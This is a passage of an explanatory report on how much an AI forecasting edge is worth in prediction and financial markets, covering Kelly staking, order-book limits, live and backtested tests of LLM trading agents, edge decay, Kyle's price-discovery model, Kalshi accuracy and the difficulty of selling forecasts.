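Bridgewater's test on liquid markets gives a rough idea of how large an edge AI might offer. Blending its AI's forecasts with the market price improved the Brier score by about 0.005. If the blended forecasts were well calibrated, that improvement equals the average squared gap between the blend and the price, so a typical gap was about seven percentage points. At a price near 50 cents, a gap of that size would grow a trader's capital by about 1% per bet, before trading costs and assuming the trader could have bought at the quoted price.

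The rule assumes the trader knows the true probability, but she has only an estimate. The table shows her average growth per bet on 50-cent contracts.

| Share of bankroll staked | True chance 60% | True chance 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.9% | +0.3% |
| 20% | +2.0% | −0.4% |
| 40% | −0.2% | −5.2% |

A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance when the true chance is 54% is right that a 50-cent contract is underpriced, but if she stakes the full Kelly amount, 20% of her money, she loses money over time. Staking a quarter of that amount gives up a little over half of the growth if her forecast is right, but keeps her in profit if she is this overconfident. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason.

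They also replayed one set of AI forecasts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, under different betting rules. Staking $10 on every apparent edge lost 10.7%, and staking in proportion to the edge lost 55.5%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% to every question, so the largest apparent edges were often the forecaster's largest mistakes. The full system, which also filtered out doubtful trades, made 15.9%, or $131 on 42 trades, but that is too few trades to show that it would keep making money.

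### When the trader's own orders move the price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how many contracts people are offering at each price. Suppose each contract pays $1 if an event happens, and 1,000 are on offer at every cent from 50 to 59. A trader who knows that the event has a 60% chance can expect to make 10 cents on each of the first thousand contracts, 9 cents on each of the next thousand, and so on down to 1 cent. Buying them all costs $5,450 and brings an expected profit of $550. She can't earn more than that, however rich she is.

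A small account can therefore compound at 2% per bet, because its orders use up little of the order book. Once the account reaches a few tens of thousands of dollars, the profit from each such market stops rising, so percentage growth falls towards zero. The trader may do somewhat better by buying slowly and letting new sellers arrive, which is the strategy in Albert Kyle's model of price impact.

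Time also limits profits because a contract ties up money until the event resolves. A 20% return in one month is better than a 30% return in a year if the trader can find another bet after the first month. Wang and colleagues therefore rank bets by expected return per 30 days, so a bet with a small edge that pays out next week can outrank one with a large edge that pays out next year.

In a deep market, a forecast is worth more to a trader with more capital. On a four-point edge, a trader with $1,000 stakes $80 and expects to make $6.40, less than the $8 FutureSearch charges for the forecast. A trader with $1 million pays the same $8, stakes $80,000 and expects to make $6,400. But in the thin market above, the same edge is worth at most $100 to either trader.

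Farboodi, Singal and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Valuing Financial Data* that the same data is worth very different amounts to different investors. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that data loses value for everyone in markets where trades move the price, and that the loss is "orders of magnitude larger for wealthier investors with large portfolios". A large fund with a good AI forecaster would therefore use it mainly on shares, bonds and currencies, and leave most prediction markets to smaller traders.

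Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018), in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, describe an advantage that large companies have in raising money. Large companies with long histories produce more data, so as computers improve, investors learn more about them than about small ones. Investors then see less risk in large companies and fund them more cheaply. In this model an investor's wealth doesn't affect the value of a forecast, so the paper doesn't show that rich traders gain more. But it suggests that better computing improves forecasts most for large companies, whose shares are generally the easiest to buy in quantity.

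### What AI traders have earned

A founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. At 2% growth per bet, that 57,000-fold gain would take about 540 successive bets, or two or three a day, so it is arithmetically possible. Another seven months at the same rate would have produced more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs had started to compete for the rest.

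Alexander believes the founder but gives no trading records. The story also comes from a conference, where someone whose bot had lost its first $35 would have had little reason to mention it. Still, the founder's explanation fits the order-book arithmetic well. A $35 account can grow very fast, unlike a $2 million account, because its trades are too small to move prices.

A trader with a better forecast can be limited by how much the market lets them bet. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes how its AI forecast 153 Kalshi markets in February and found 24 where it disagreed with the price by enough to bet. The company left out sports and cryptocurrency because it says specialist traders have the advantage there. It divided a hypothetical $100,000 equally among the 24 markets and checked the real order books. It could have invested only about $50,000 and completely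 filled only eight of the positions.

The largest edge was on a market about SpaceX launches, where the AI's forecast was 45% and the price was 6%, but the order book had room for only $60. About $15,700 of the $50,000 went into four bets that depended on the same Democratic primary in Texas, so the 24 positions were less diversified than they appear. FutureSearch placed no real trades, and the opening positions are evidence of how much money the markets could absorb, not of whether the forecasts were right. Its founder also told Alexander that the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general market rises and falls. Alexander notes that this could be luck.

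Exchanges sometimes pay to increase how much traders can bet. Kalshi rewards traders who keep offers open near the best price, which attracts offers even in markets where almost nobody trades. *ChatGPT + $20k + Grammys* (whirligigbear, 2025) describes placing about $20,000 in bets on obscure Grammy awards using ChatGPT's probabilities and no knowledge of jazz. The trader hoped to make $1,000 to $2,000 and would have bet more if more contracts had been on offer. The method relied on careless counterparties, and the trader advised against using it in busy markets.

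#### Tests with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known live test. Six leading AI models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026, with web search and the same instructions. All six lost money, between 16% and 31%. In the last four weeks the models also traded on Polymarket with real money, and lost about 1% on average there, against 23% on Kalshi over the same weeks. They could search the whole exchange on Polymarket, but had a fixed list of 29 types of market on Kalshi. The researchers couldn't tell whether this or better prices explained the smaller losses.

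Trading costs are one likely reason for the losses, since the six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi and the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents on these markets. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 is immediately down 4%. The models also lacked the research steps that forecasting startups add, and newer models have since replaced them. Each model had only one account, so luck played a large part. xAI's model, which led in the first month, was up 15.5% on 6 February and ended down 20%.

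*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) has a far larger sample. In one of its two systems, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each with an AI agent that traded a dozen joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit. The agents paid 2.3% on every swap, and little that anyone could research affects the prices of joke coins, so this was a poor place to look for a forecasting edge.

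Their second system traded a wider range of assets, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Its agents made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for similar human traders. The agents borrowed just as much to trade in volatile markets as in calm ones. The researchers also gave 416 recorded situations to several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, so a stronger model wouldn't obviously have helped.

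#### False edges in past data

Many published successes come from backtests, in which an agent trades on historical data. A backtest can show an edge that never existed. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to share prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule was trading on news before it was published. When he matched them by the minute of publication, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

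Models may also have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which wasn't clearly different from zero.

He then removed these errors and ran six models 91 times on 56 large American companies, in one rising market, one falling market and one crash. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks would explain. That exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents bought shares with good news but did just as well when he removed the headlines. The models were small to mid-sized, and large American companies are among the hardest shares to gain an edge in, so better systems might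 still find one in less closely watched shares.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports the opposite, that AI agents can trade profitably in live markets and often beat simply holding the asset. But one agent design's returns on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which AI model it used. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended about five points apart on average. A profitable run over a few weeks or months is therefore weak evidence of skill.

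Researchers mostly test general models with simple instructions, because owners keep profitable systems out of these tests and off leaderboards. As a result, failures are well documented, while most claims of success come from the systems' owners.

### How fast an edge decays

A trader's edge shrinks as others learn the same method, a process called edge decay. The best measurements come from academic research on shares, because a journal's publication date shows roughly when a method became widely known. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics that earlier research had found to predict returns, such as whether a share had recently risen. For each characteristic, they tested a hypothetical strategy of buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

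| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| The years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

After adjusting for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns from trading on them were 26% lower after the original study's data ended, and 58% lower after publication, than during the period the study covered. Some of the 26% drop happened because researchers who test many predictors will find a few that worked by chance. Since the predictors hadn't yet been published, 26% is the most that chance could explain. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the predictors and traded on them. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, as did bets against the shares that the predictors ranked lowest, which supports this explanation.

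Returns didn't fall to zero. They held up better where shares were hard to trade or unusually risky to hold, because fewer traders were able to correct the price. So the conditions that limit how much a trader can earn from an advantage also help the advantage last.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies, published from October 2021 to May 2024, were good or bad news for each company. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. Buying shares after good overnight news and betting against them after bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The gains were largest in small companies and after bad news, where prices took a day or two to adjust fully.

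The edge faded over the period. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang say this is consistent with more investors using language models, but call the evidence suggestive. The spread of ChatGPT can't explain the first drop, since OpenAI released it only at the end of November 2022. That drop may be due to chance, because the first figure covers a single quarter, or to professional traders who already had other tools for reading news. Wider use of language models fits the later declines better.

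Trading costs also make the strategy much less attractive than it looks. A trader who replaces the whole portfolio every day buys and sells on both the long and short sides, making four trades for each dollar on a side, so a cost of 0.085% per trade would use up the entire 0.34%. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from it. In i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira later said that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

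*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) repeats the experiment with Bloomberg headlines and finds that a one-step improvement in the model's rating predicts a 0.21% higher return the next day. It also finds that a query designed to detect what the model has memorized can predict returns by itself. Anyone measuring decay this way should check that the early profits were real, because profits from memorized outcomes would also seem to fade after the model's training data ended.

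### How trading firms protect an edge

The most famous example of a trading advantage kept private is that of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades on statistical models. Its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside money in 1993 and later bought out the remaining outside investors, so current and former staff now own almost all of it.

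Renaissance also keeps Medallion to roughly $10 billion by paying out profits. At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $270 billion in ten years, more than the fund could invest in its many small edges. Renaissance's other funds, which it runs for outside investors, trade more slowly and have earned much less. Because Medallion has no outside investors to persuade, the firm can say very little about how it works. Few trading firms disclose as much about a forecasting system as Bridgewater did in 2025.

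A cap on size limits the firm's own effect on prices, but it doesn't stop employees from leaving with the method. Trading firms therefore divide up knowledge of their systems, have staff sign confidentiality agreements, and often pay people who resign to stay out of the industry for a year or so. Some of what a former employee knows is out of date by the time they can work for a rival, so these non-competes are most useful when an edge decays quickly.

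In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had left to join it earlier that year, accusing them of taking a valuable and secret options-trading strategy. Jane Street hadn't held the traders to a non-compete. It said its profits from the strategy fell by about half in March, soon after Millennium began to trade. The defendants denied wrongdoing and argued that the traders were using their general skill and experience. The two sides settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether Millennium had copied anything.

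The lawsuit made the secret harder to keep. Lawyers disclosed at a public hearing that the strategy involved options in India and had earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023. The press coverage drew the attention of India's market regulator, which in July 2025 accused Jane Street of manipulating share indices and temporarily barred it from trading there. Jane Street denied the accusation. If the regulator is right, part of the profit came from moving prices rather than predicting them, so the case is uncertain evidence of what a forecast can earn.

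### When others can predict or copy the trades

A rival can sometimes predict a trader's moves without seeing the trader's method. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a fairly simple AI model on the past holdings of 1,706 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2023. After learning from five years of a fund's data, the model predicted whether the manager would buy more of each stock, sell some, or hold in each of the next eight quarters. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action.

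The least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable ones by 0.79 percentage points over the year after their trades. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, and those who had been in the job longer or ran several funds at once were easier.

Cohen and colleagues don't show that predictability causes the poor returns. Rivals may trade ahead of predictable managers, or these managers may just be following routines that other investors already know. Mutual funds are also easier to study than hedge funds because they have to publish their holdings regularly. The model predicts only the direction of a trade over a whole quarter, which would be too slow for copying a firm that holds shares for a few hours or days.

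Copying is easier on Polymarket, which records completed trades on a public blockchain under pseudonymous addresses (*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, 2026). Anyone can pick out an account with a good record and follow it. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) presents AI agents that explain an account's trades using its history, market conditions and outside news, which could help a follower work out the reasoning behind a bet. To hide a good forecaster there, its owner has to spread its trades over many accounts.

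Copying a bet usually earns less than making it first. The whirligigbear post explains this with the Grammy bets. By the time a follower arrives, the best offers have gone, and the remaining sellers have seen the first trade and kept their prices the same, perhaps because they know something. A follower can therefore pay the same price as the first trader and still be making a worse bet. But the follower's purchases push up the price, which hurts the original trader if she is still buying.

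Forecasters that use the same AI model may also make the same trades without copying each other. In the cryptocurrency contest that Barton and colleagues studied, every account ran on the same version of the Chinese model Qwen, though each user chose the settings and could add instructions. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks.

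## How much of a secret forecast shows up in market prices?

A trader can profit from a secret forecast only by trading on it, and her trades push the price towards the forecast. Anyone can then see the price for free. Economists call this price discovery, and it is the main reason to think that good private forecasters will inform the public even if their owners never publish anything. How well it works depends on how many traders have the forecast, what it cost them, and whether a market exists for the question.

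### One trader who knows

The standard model of this process comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Suppose a share trades at $50. Its true value, which everyone will learn later, has a standard deviation of $10, so it will usually be between $40 and $60. One trader already knows the true value. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to it, such as needing cash. Their orders add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Market makers set the price and take the other side of the net total of all orders. They see only that total, so they can't tell the informed trader's order from the noise.

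Here v is the true value, p₀ is the starting price, x is the informed trader's order, and u is the noise traders' order. The standard deviations of v and u are σv and σu. The solution takes four steps.

1. Market makers raise the price by some amount λ for each share of net buying, so the price is p₀ + λ(x + u).
2. The trader expects the noise to average zero, so her expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx) × x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. At that point her own order has moved the price halfway from p₀ to v.
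3. Market makers compete with each other until they only break even, so the price has to equal the best estimate of v given the total order. With normally distributed quantities, this means that λ is the covariance of v with the total order, divided by the variance of the total order.
4. Only one value of λ satisfies both conditions, and it is σv / 2σu. The trader then buys σu / σv shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced.

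Here λ is half a cent per share, and the trader buys 100 shares per dollar of underpricing. If the true value is $60, she buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $55 on average and earns her $5 per share, or $5,000. Her average profit over all possible values, σv × σu / 2, is also $5,000.

The price ends up containing half of the trader's information, meaning the variance of the true value given the price is 50 instead of 100. The standard deviation falls only from $10 to about $7.07, so someone who relies on the price still makes errors about 71% as large as before. If the trader's forecast is good but imperfect, the price contains half of what the forecast would have revealed.

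More noise trading leaves the price just as informative about the forecast, because the trader increases her order in proportion. If noise trading doubles, her order and her profit double too.

#### How long it takes

In the version with many rounds of trading, the trader spreads out her orders because buying early raises her profit now but leaks information that reduces her profit later (Vives 2009, *Information and Learning in Markets*). When trading is continuous, her information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reflects all of it by the end.

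The public therefore gets the whole forecast eventually, but late. If one trader knows an election result six months in advance, the price will contain half of her information after three months and all of it only when the result is about to come out. By then, the forecast has lost much of its value to people who need time to prepare.

Private information reaches prices faster when traders must disclose their trades. Vives describes a 2001 model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which an informed trader must report each trade before the next round. She responds by mixing random orders into her real ones, but the price is still more informative at every stage than without disclosure. Polymarket's public record of trades should have a similar effect, although a weaker one because its accounts are pseudonymous.

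### Several traders with the same forecast

A single trader holds back because her own order moves the price against her. If N traders have the same forecast, each considers how her order affects the price she pays, but not how it affects the others. Each therefore buys (v − p₀) / ((N + 1)λ) shares, and together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way to the true value. The price contains the same share of their information, and their combined profit is σv × σu × √N / (N + 1). The more general model in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Imperfect Competition in Sequential Auction Markets* (Boco, Germain and Rousseau, 2014) gives the same share of information when forecasts are perfect and there is one round of trading.

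If there are four traders and the true value is $60, each trader buys 500 shares. The price rises to $58 on average, so each makes an average of $2 a share, or $1,000.

| Traders with the forecast | Share of it in the price | Combined profit | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $4,714 | $2,357 |
| 4 | 80% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 9 | 90% | $3,000 | $333 |
| 99 | 99% | $995 | $10 |

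The noise traders lose what the informed traders gain, so competition between forecasters helps them as well as people who only read the price.

Competition also removes most of the delay. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that several traders with the same information reveal most of it very rapidly, because any trader who waits loses profits to the others. In the limit of continuous trading, they reveal all of it at once. This is the best argument for leaving forecasts private. If five firms build equally good AI forecasters that agree with each other, prices will show the public most of what the firms know almost immediately, at least on questions with an active market.

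#### When forecasts differ

Firms whose systems give them different information reveal less of it through trading. In a 1996 model by Foster and Viswanathan, summarised by Vives, each trader has part of the information, and the less the traders' information overlaps, the less the price contains. Late in trading, each trader also holds back in the hope that the others will reveal what they know. Economists used this model for 30 years before *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (Choi and Larsen, 2026) gave a general proof that it has an equilibrium.

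Boco and colleagues found that if the forecasts are noisy enough, traders play the waiting game throughout. When there are many traders or many rounds, some noise can even raise traders' profits, because competition can't eliminate all the profit from each trader's forecast. They also cite two empirical studies. One found that information entered prices gradually, as Kyle's model predicts, and the other found that trading ahead of earnings announcements better fits the model with several partly informed traders.

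AI forecasters built on the same underlying model probably overlap a lot, as the joke-coin agents did. Both their shared information and their shared mistakes should therefore enter prices quickly, since the price moves towards what traders believe, whether or not they are right.

Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, consider markets in which many traders have one piece of information and only a few have another. As the first group grows, the market behaves more and more as if the market makers knew the widely held information themselves. So if thousands of traders use the same public AI model, the price will already reflect its forecasts, and a firm with a better private system can profit only from what its system adds. If no other firm has that added information, Kyle's model implies that the price will reflect about half of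 it.

### Why prices can't contain everything

In the table, the price gets closer to the true value as more traders join, but each trader earns less. If a forecast costs each trader $1,000, four of them can break even. A fifth would reduce each trader's earnings to $745 before the cost of the forecast, so she stays out, and the price moves only 80% of the way to the true value.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect everything forecasters know. If they did, anyone could get the forecast for free by reading the price, and nobody would pay to make one. But if nobody made forecasts, prices would contain no information, and making one would be very profitable. So prices settle in between, with just enough error to reward the people who correct them.

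Cheaper forecasts move that point closer to the truth. At $8, the price FutureSearch charged for a forecast, 115 traders could break even in the example, and the market price would contain more than 99% of the forecast. But a forecast that anyone can buy for $8 isn't secret. Secret forecasts would come from systems better than anything on sale, so competitors would have to build an equally good system. If only two or three firms can afford to, the share of the forecast in the market price will be closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

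#### Too much forecasting or too little

Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, ask whether traders spend the right amount on information when others can learn from the price. In their model, many small traders each choose how much to spend on a forecast, then submit orders specifying how much they would buy at every possible price. They find two opposing effects.

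- A trader who acts boldly on her forecast makes the price more informative for everyone else. She gets nothing for this, so traders act too timidly on their own forecasts and spend too little on them.
- Her mistakes also move the price. Since other people's orders depend on the price, they end up holding more or less of the asset than they should. She doesn't bear that cost, so traders act too boldly and spend too much.

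The second effect is larger when traders buy less as the price rises, and the first is larger when they buy more because they read a higher price as good news.

Pavan and colleagues prove that, except by coincidence, a government cannot correct both how people trade and how much they spend on information with a tax or subsidy based only on the price and each trader's own trades. Getting people to trade correctly determines the tax almost completely, so the government cannot also adjust it to correct their spending on information. The problem arises because traders' errors are partly shared, as they would be if the traders relied on the same news sources or, presumably, the same AI models. If the errors were independent, the tax that corrected trading would also correct the spending.

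Two schemes work in the model. If the government can verify what traders spend on information, it can tax or subsidise that spending directly. Otherwise, it can make each trader's tax rate depend on the total volume of trading. Traders don't know the total when they place their orders, so a better forecast also helps them predict their tax rate, and the government can use this to make information more or less attractive. The best rate in the model is zero for the tax politicians usually propose, a fixed percentage of every trade. That tax changes how people respond to the price but not how strongly they respond to their own forecasts.

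Their measure of welfare counts the traders and the asset's suppliers. It leaves out people who never trade but use the price to make decisions, such as a company planning a factory or an official watching the odds of a war. Counting them would strengthen the case that there is too little forecasting.

### How accurate prediction-market prices are

If trading brings forecasts into prices, prices should be accurate. In the largest recent test, Kalshi's own researchers studied bets from the company's launch in 2021 to the middle of 2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) puts the count at 2.3 million bets. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) puts it at 2.24 million resolved markets, a more likely unit given how much people trade there. The Brier score was 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months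 earlier. Prices were most accurate on elections and economic data, and less so on sport and on "mentions" markets, where people bet on which words a politician will say.

Hoffman's article describes these scores as on a par with superforecasters', but the comparison doesn't mean much because the questions were different. Many Kalshi contracts are about events that are very unlikely or nearly certain. If an event has a 2% chance and the price is 2 cents, the expected Brier score is about 0.02, so a market full of long shots can score that well without much insight from traders.

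Comparing prices with other forecasts of the same events is more informative. In a Federal Reserve paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices on economic data and interest rates with surveys of professionals and forecasts implied by financial markets. They concluded that Kalshi is a valuable benchmark because it updates continuously. Katz told Fortune (2026) that Kalshi's predictions are "on par" with the New York Fed's survey of the banks it trades with, which comes out about every six weeks. Where Kalshi was more accurate, he said, much of the advantage came from the Fed's September 2024 meeting, when Kalshi's traders gave more weight than others to the half-point cut that the Fed then made. One meeting is weak evidence of a lasting advantage, so I would rely on Kalshi's speed more than its accuracy.

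#### Errors that survive

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), an independent study, found a consistent bias in Kalshi's prices. It covered over 300,000 prices from 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached closing. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones won more often, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

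The error in probability is smaller than these losses suggest. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two points, but its buyers lose 40% on average. To reproduce the pattern in a model, Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that people disagree moderately and that the average belief is about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Someone who reads a cheap contract's price as a probability will therefore slightly overestimate the true probability, and can correct for this.

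The bias was present in every year of the data, though it seemed to weaken in early 2025, and it appeared in the busiest fifth of markets as well as the quietest. Better-informed traders might be expected to remove such a simple bias, but Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the reward is too small. Traders who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. The median contract attracted only about $9,000 in total bets, and even the top tenth averaged about $526,000, so a professional firm couldn't invest much. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that errors of this kind will persist, since nobody corrects a mistake when the correction pays less than it costs. Bürgi and colleagues also suggest that traders may not have known about the bias, in which case publishing the study may reduce it.

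Other platforms also report accurate prices. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the operator's own report, covers 1,141 markets over 12 years and finds that stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. This mostly measures calibration, and a well-calibrated market can still miss a great deal of information. If it rains on 30% of days, a market that says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Bridgewater found that an AI forecast could improve on liquid market prices, which suggests that prices were missing some information as recently as 2025.

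### Forecasts that never reach a price

According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), many important questions still have no market worth trading in, even though prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month. Kyle's model shows why new markets don't fill the gap by themselves. The informed trader's profit is proportional to noise trading, so if the noise in the example were 10 shares instead of 1,000, she would make $50 instead of $5,000. The price would still contain half of her information if she traded, but she probably wouldn't make the forecast for $50. Subsidising the market could make the forecast worth her while.

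A private forecast sometimes shows up in the price of a related asset. *Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment* (Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2007) cites a 1984 study by Richard Roll, which found that citrus futures prices could improve on public weather forecasts because traders' private information about the weather affected them. This works when one event dominates the price of one asset, as a frost does for oranges. The collapse of a peace agreement is usually one of hundreds of small influences on any price, so an outsider can't pick it out.

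Even in a good market, the price is only one number. If a contract on a border war rises from 20 to 35 cents, a foreign ministry can see that traders think war is more likely, but not why, or what might prevent it. The ministry also can't be sure that the rise reflects new information, since noise traders account for half the variation in orders in Kyle's model. A forecasting system can produce much more than a probability for one event. If a trading firm had made Mantic's scenario forecasts for the S&P 500, each company's share price would have combined its scenarios, and nobody could have recovered them from the price.

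#### Projects that may be cancelled

Prices are also a poor way to learn about outcomes that people can still change, because acting on a price can eliminate the profit of the trader who moved it. Dow and colleagues model a firm that looks at its own share price before deciding whether to make an investment.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and will bring in either $130 million or $90 million, with equal chances. The firm expects to gain $10 million, so it will go ahead unless the market's estimate of the chance of success falls below 25%. A speculator finds out that the project will fail and bets against the firm's shares. If the price after her trade implies a 40% chance of success, the market values the project at $6 million when it will lose $10 million, and she profits from the difference. If heavier selling pushes the estimate below 25%, the firm cancels the project, its value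 falls to zero, and she earns nothing. Her information saves the firm $10 million, but she still has to cover the cost of getting it.

Speculators who expect this will put less effort into studying projects that might be cancelled, which are the ones where a warning would be useful. In Dow and colleagues' model, speculators study existing businesses more than new projects, and so earn more from what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge than from discovery. They also gather more information when investment looks profitable, so prices become less informative when prospects worsen. Shareholders can even gain from having managers who are somewhat too keen to invest, because speculators then have more reason to study the firm's projects.

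The problem is worse on a prediction market, where a trader can lose money if the price alerts people who then prevent the event. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disease outbreak passes a certain size costs 10 cents, and a private AI system puts the chance at 60% unless health officials step in. Its owner buys until the price reaches 50 cents. Officials notice, start vaccinating and stop the outbreak, and the contracts pay nothing. An owner who expects this will buy far fewer contracts, or none, especially if officials watch the market closely, so the price may never rise enough to alert anyone.

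## Why would the owner of a good forecaster sell access or publish?

An owner who foresees a disease outbreak may not be able to earn much by trading on it, but a health ministry might pay well for the warning. Selling it is difficult, though, because a buyer can't tell what a forecast is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in a 1962 paper on invention.

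Suppose a startup tells a shipping company that it has an excellent forecast of whether a canal will close next month. If the startup reveals that the chance is 35%, the company can reroute its ships without paying for the forecast. If the startup won't reveal the number first, the company would be paying for a forecast that might be no better than its own guess.

Buyers can also copy information for almost nothing and pass it on, so each customer is a possible competitor. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) conclude in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* that trade in information may work only if it relies on sophisticated contracts or the seller's reputation.

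The owner of a good forecaster can publish its old forecasts as proof of skill and charge for new ones. Whereas an inventor who reveals last year's invention may give away something valuable, old forecasts are worth almost nothing once everyone knows what happened.

### Proving that a forecaster is good

A track record has to be long to prove much. Suppose the market says 50% and a forecaster correctly says 54%. Her average gain in Brier score is the square of the difference, 0.0016. But on any single question she does about 0.04 better or worse than the market, depending on the outcome. Because of this luck, she needs about 2,500 independent questions before her average gain is twice its standard error. With a ten-point advantage she needs about 400, still far more than the fifty or so in the Metaculus Cup.

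AI makes a long forecasting record affordable. FutureSearch advertises 5 to 11 cents per question for large batches, so 2,500 forecasts would cost $125 to $275. Good questions are now scarcer than forecasts, as Mantic found when training its model.

Someone outside the company also has to score its forecasts, because otherwise it could run ten systems and advertise only the luckiest. Tournaments prevent most of this, which is why startups give them forecasts for free. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, says he invested in Preseen because of its public record: first out of 164 entrants in a Metaculus bot tournament last autumn, third out of 1,283 in the spring cup, and first in a finance tournament in the second quarter of 2026. But a team can still enter ForecastBench anonymously, then claim a good result later and never mention a bad one.

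Trading in public is another way to prove a forecaster's skill. FutureSearch (2026) posts the results of two Kalshi portfolios, one simulated and one using real money. By August 11, the simulated portfolio had gained 49.8% since late February, with 44 winning positions and 39 losing ones. The real one, which held about $106,000, had gained 5.9% since June 9. The real result is more believable because simulated orders don't use up the offers on the market, but it covers only two months. The profit on such a small account wouldn't support a team of 11, so the account is probably worth more to the company as advertising.

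### A precise forecast for one buyer or a vague one for many

An owner with a good reputation still has to decide how many customers to serve. In Kyle's example, one trader who knows a share's true value earns $5,000 on average, while 99 traders who all know it earn $995 in total. An owner who sold the forecast to all 99 could therefore collect no more than $995.

Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied two ways for a seller to protect the value of information: limiting the number of buyers and adding random error to what they receive. According to Bergemann and Ottaviani's summary, a seller might do best with either, both or neither, depending on the circumstances. But if the seller can give each buyer a different error, selling the information with errors to many buyers can earn more than selling them the accurate version.

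Kyle's model can show why. Suppose the owner sends each of the 99 buyers a different and very vague forecast, which explains only 2% of the variance in the share's value. It reduces a buyer's typical error from $10 to about $9.90, so each of them trades cautiously and the price doesn't jump straight to the true value. Their errors also partly cancel out when their orders reach the market. If N buyers have independent forecasts that each explain a share ρ of the variance, their combined profit is

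σv × σu × √(Nρ) / (2 + (N − 1)ρ)

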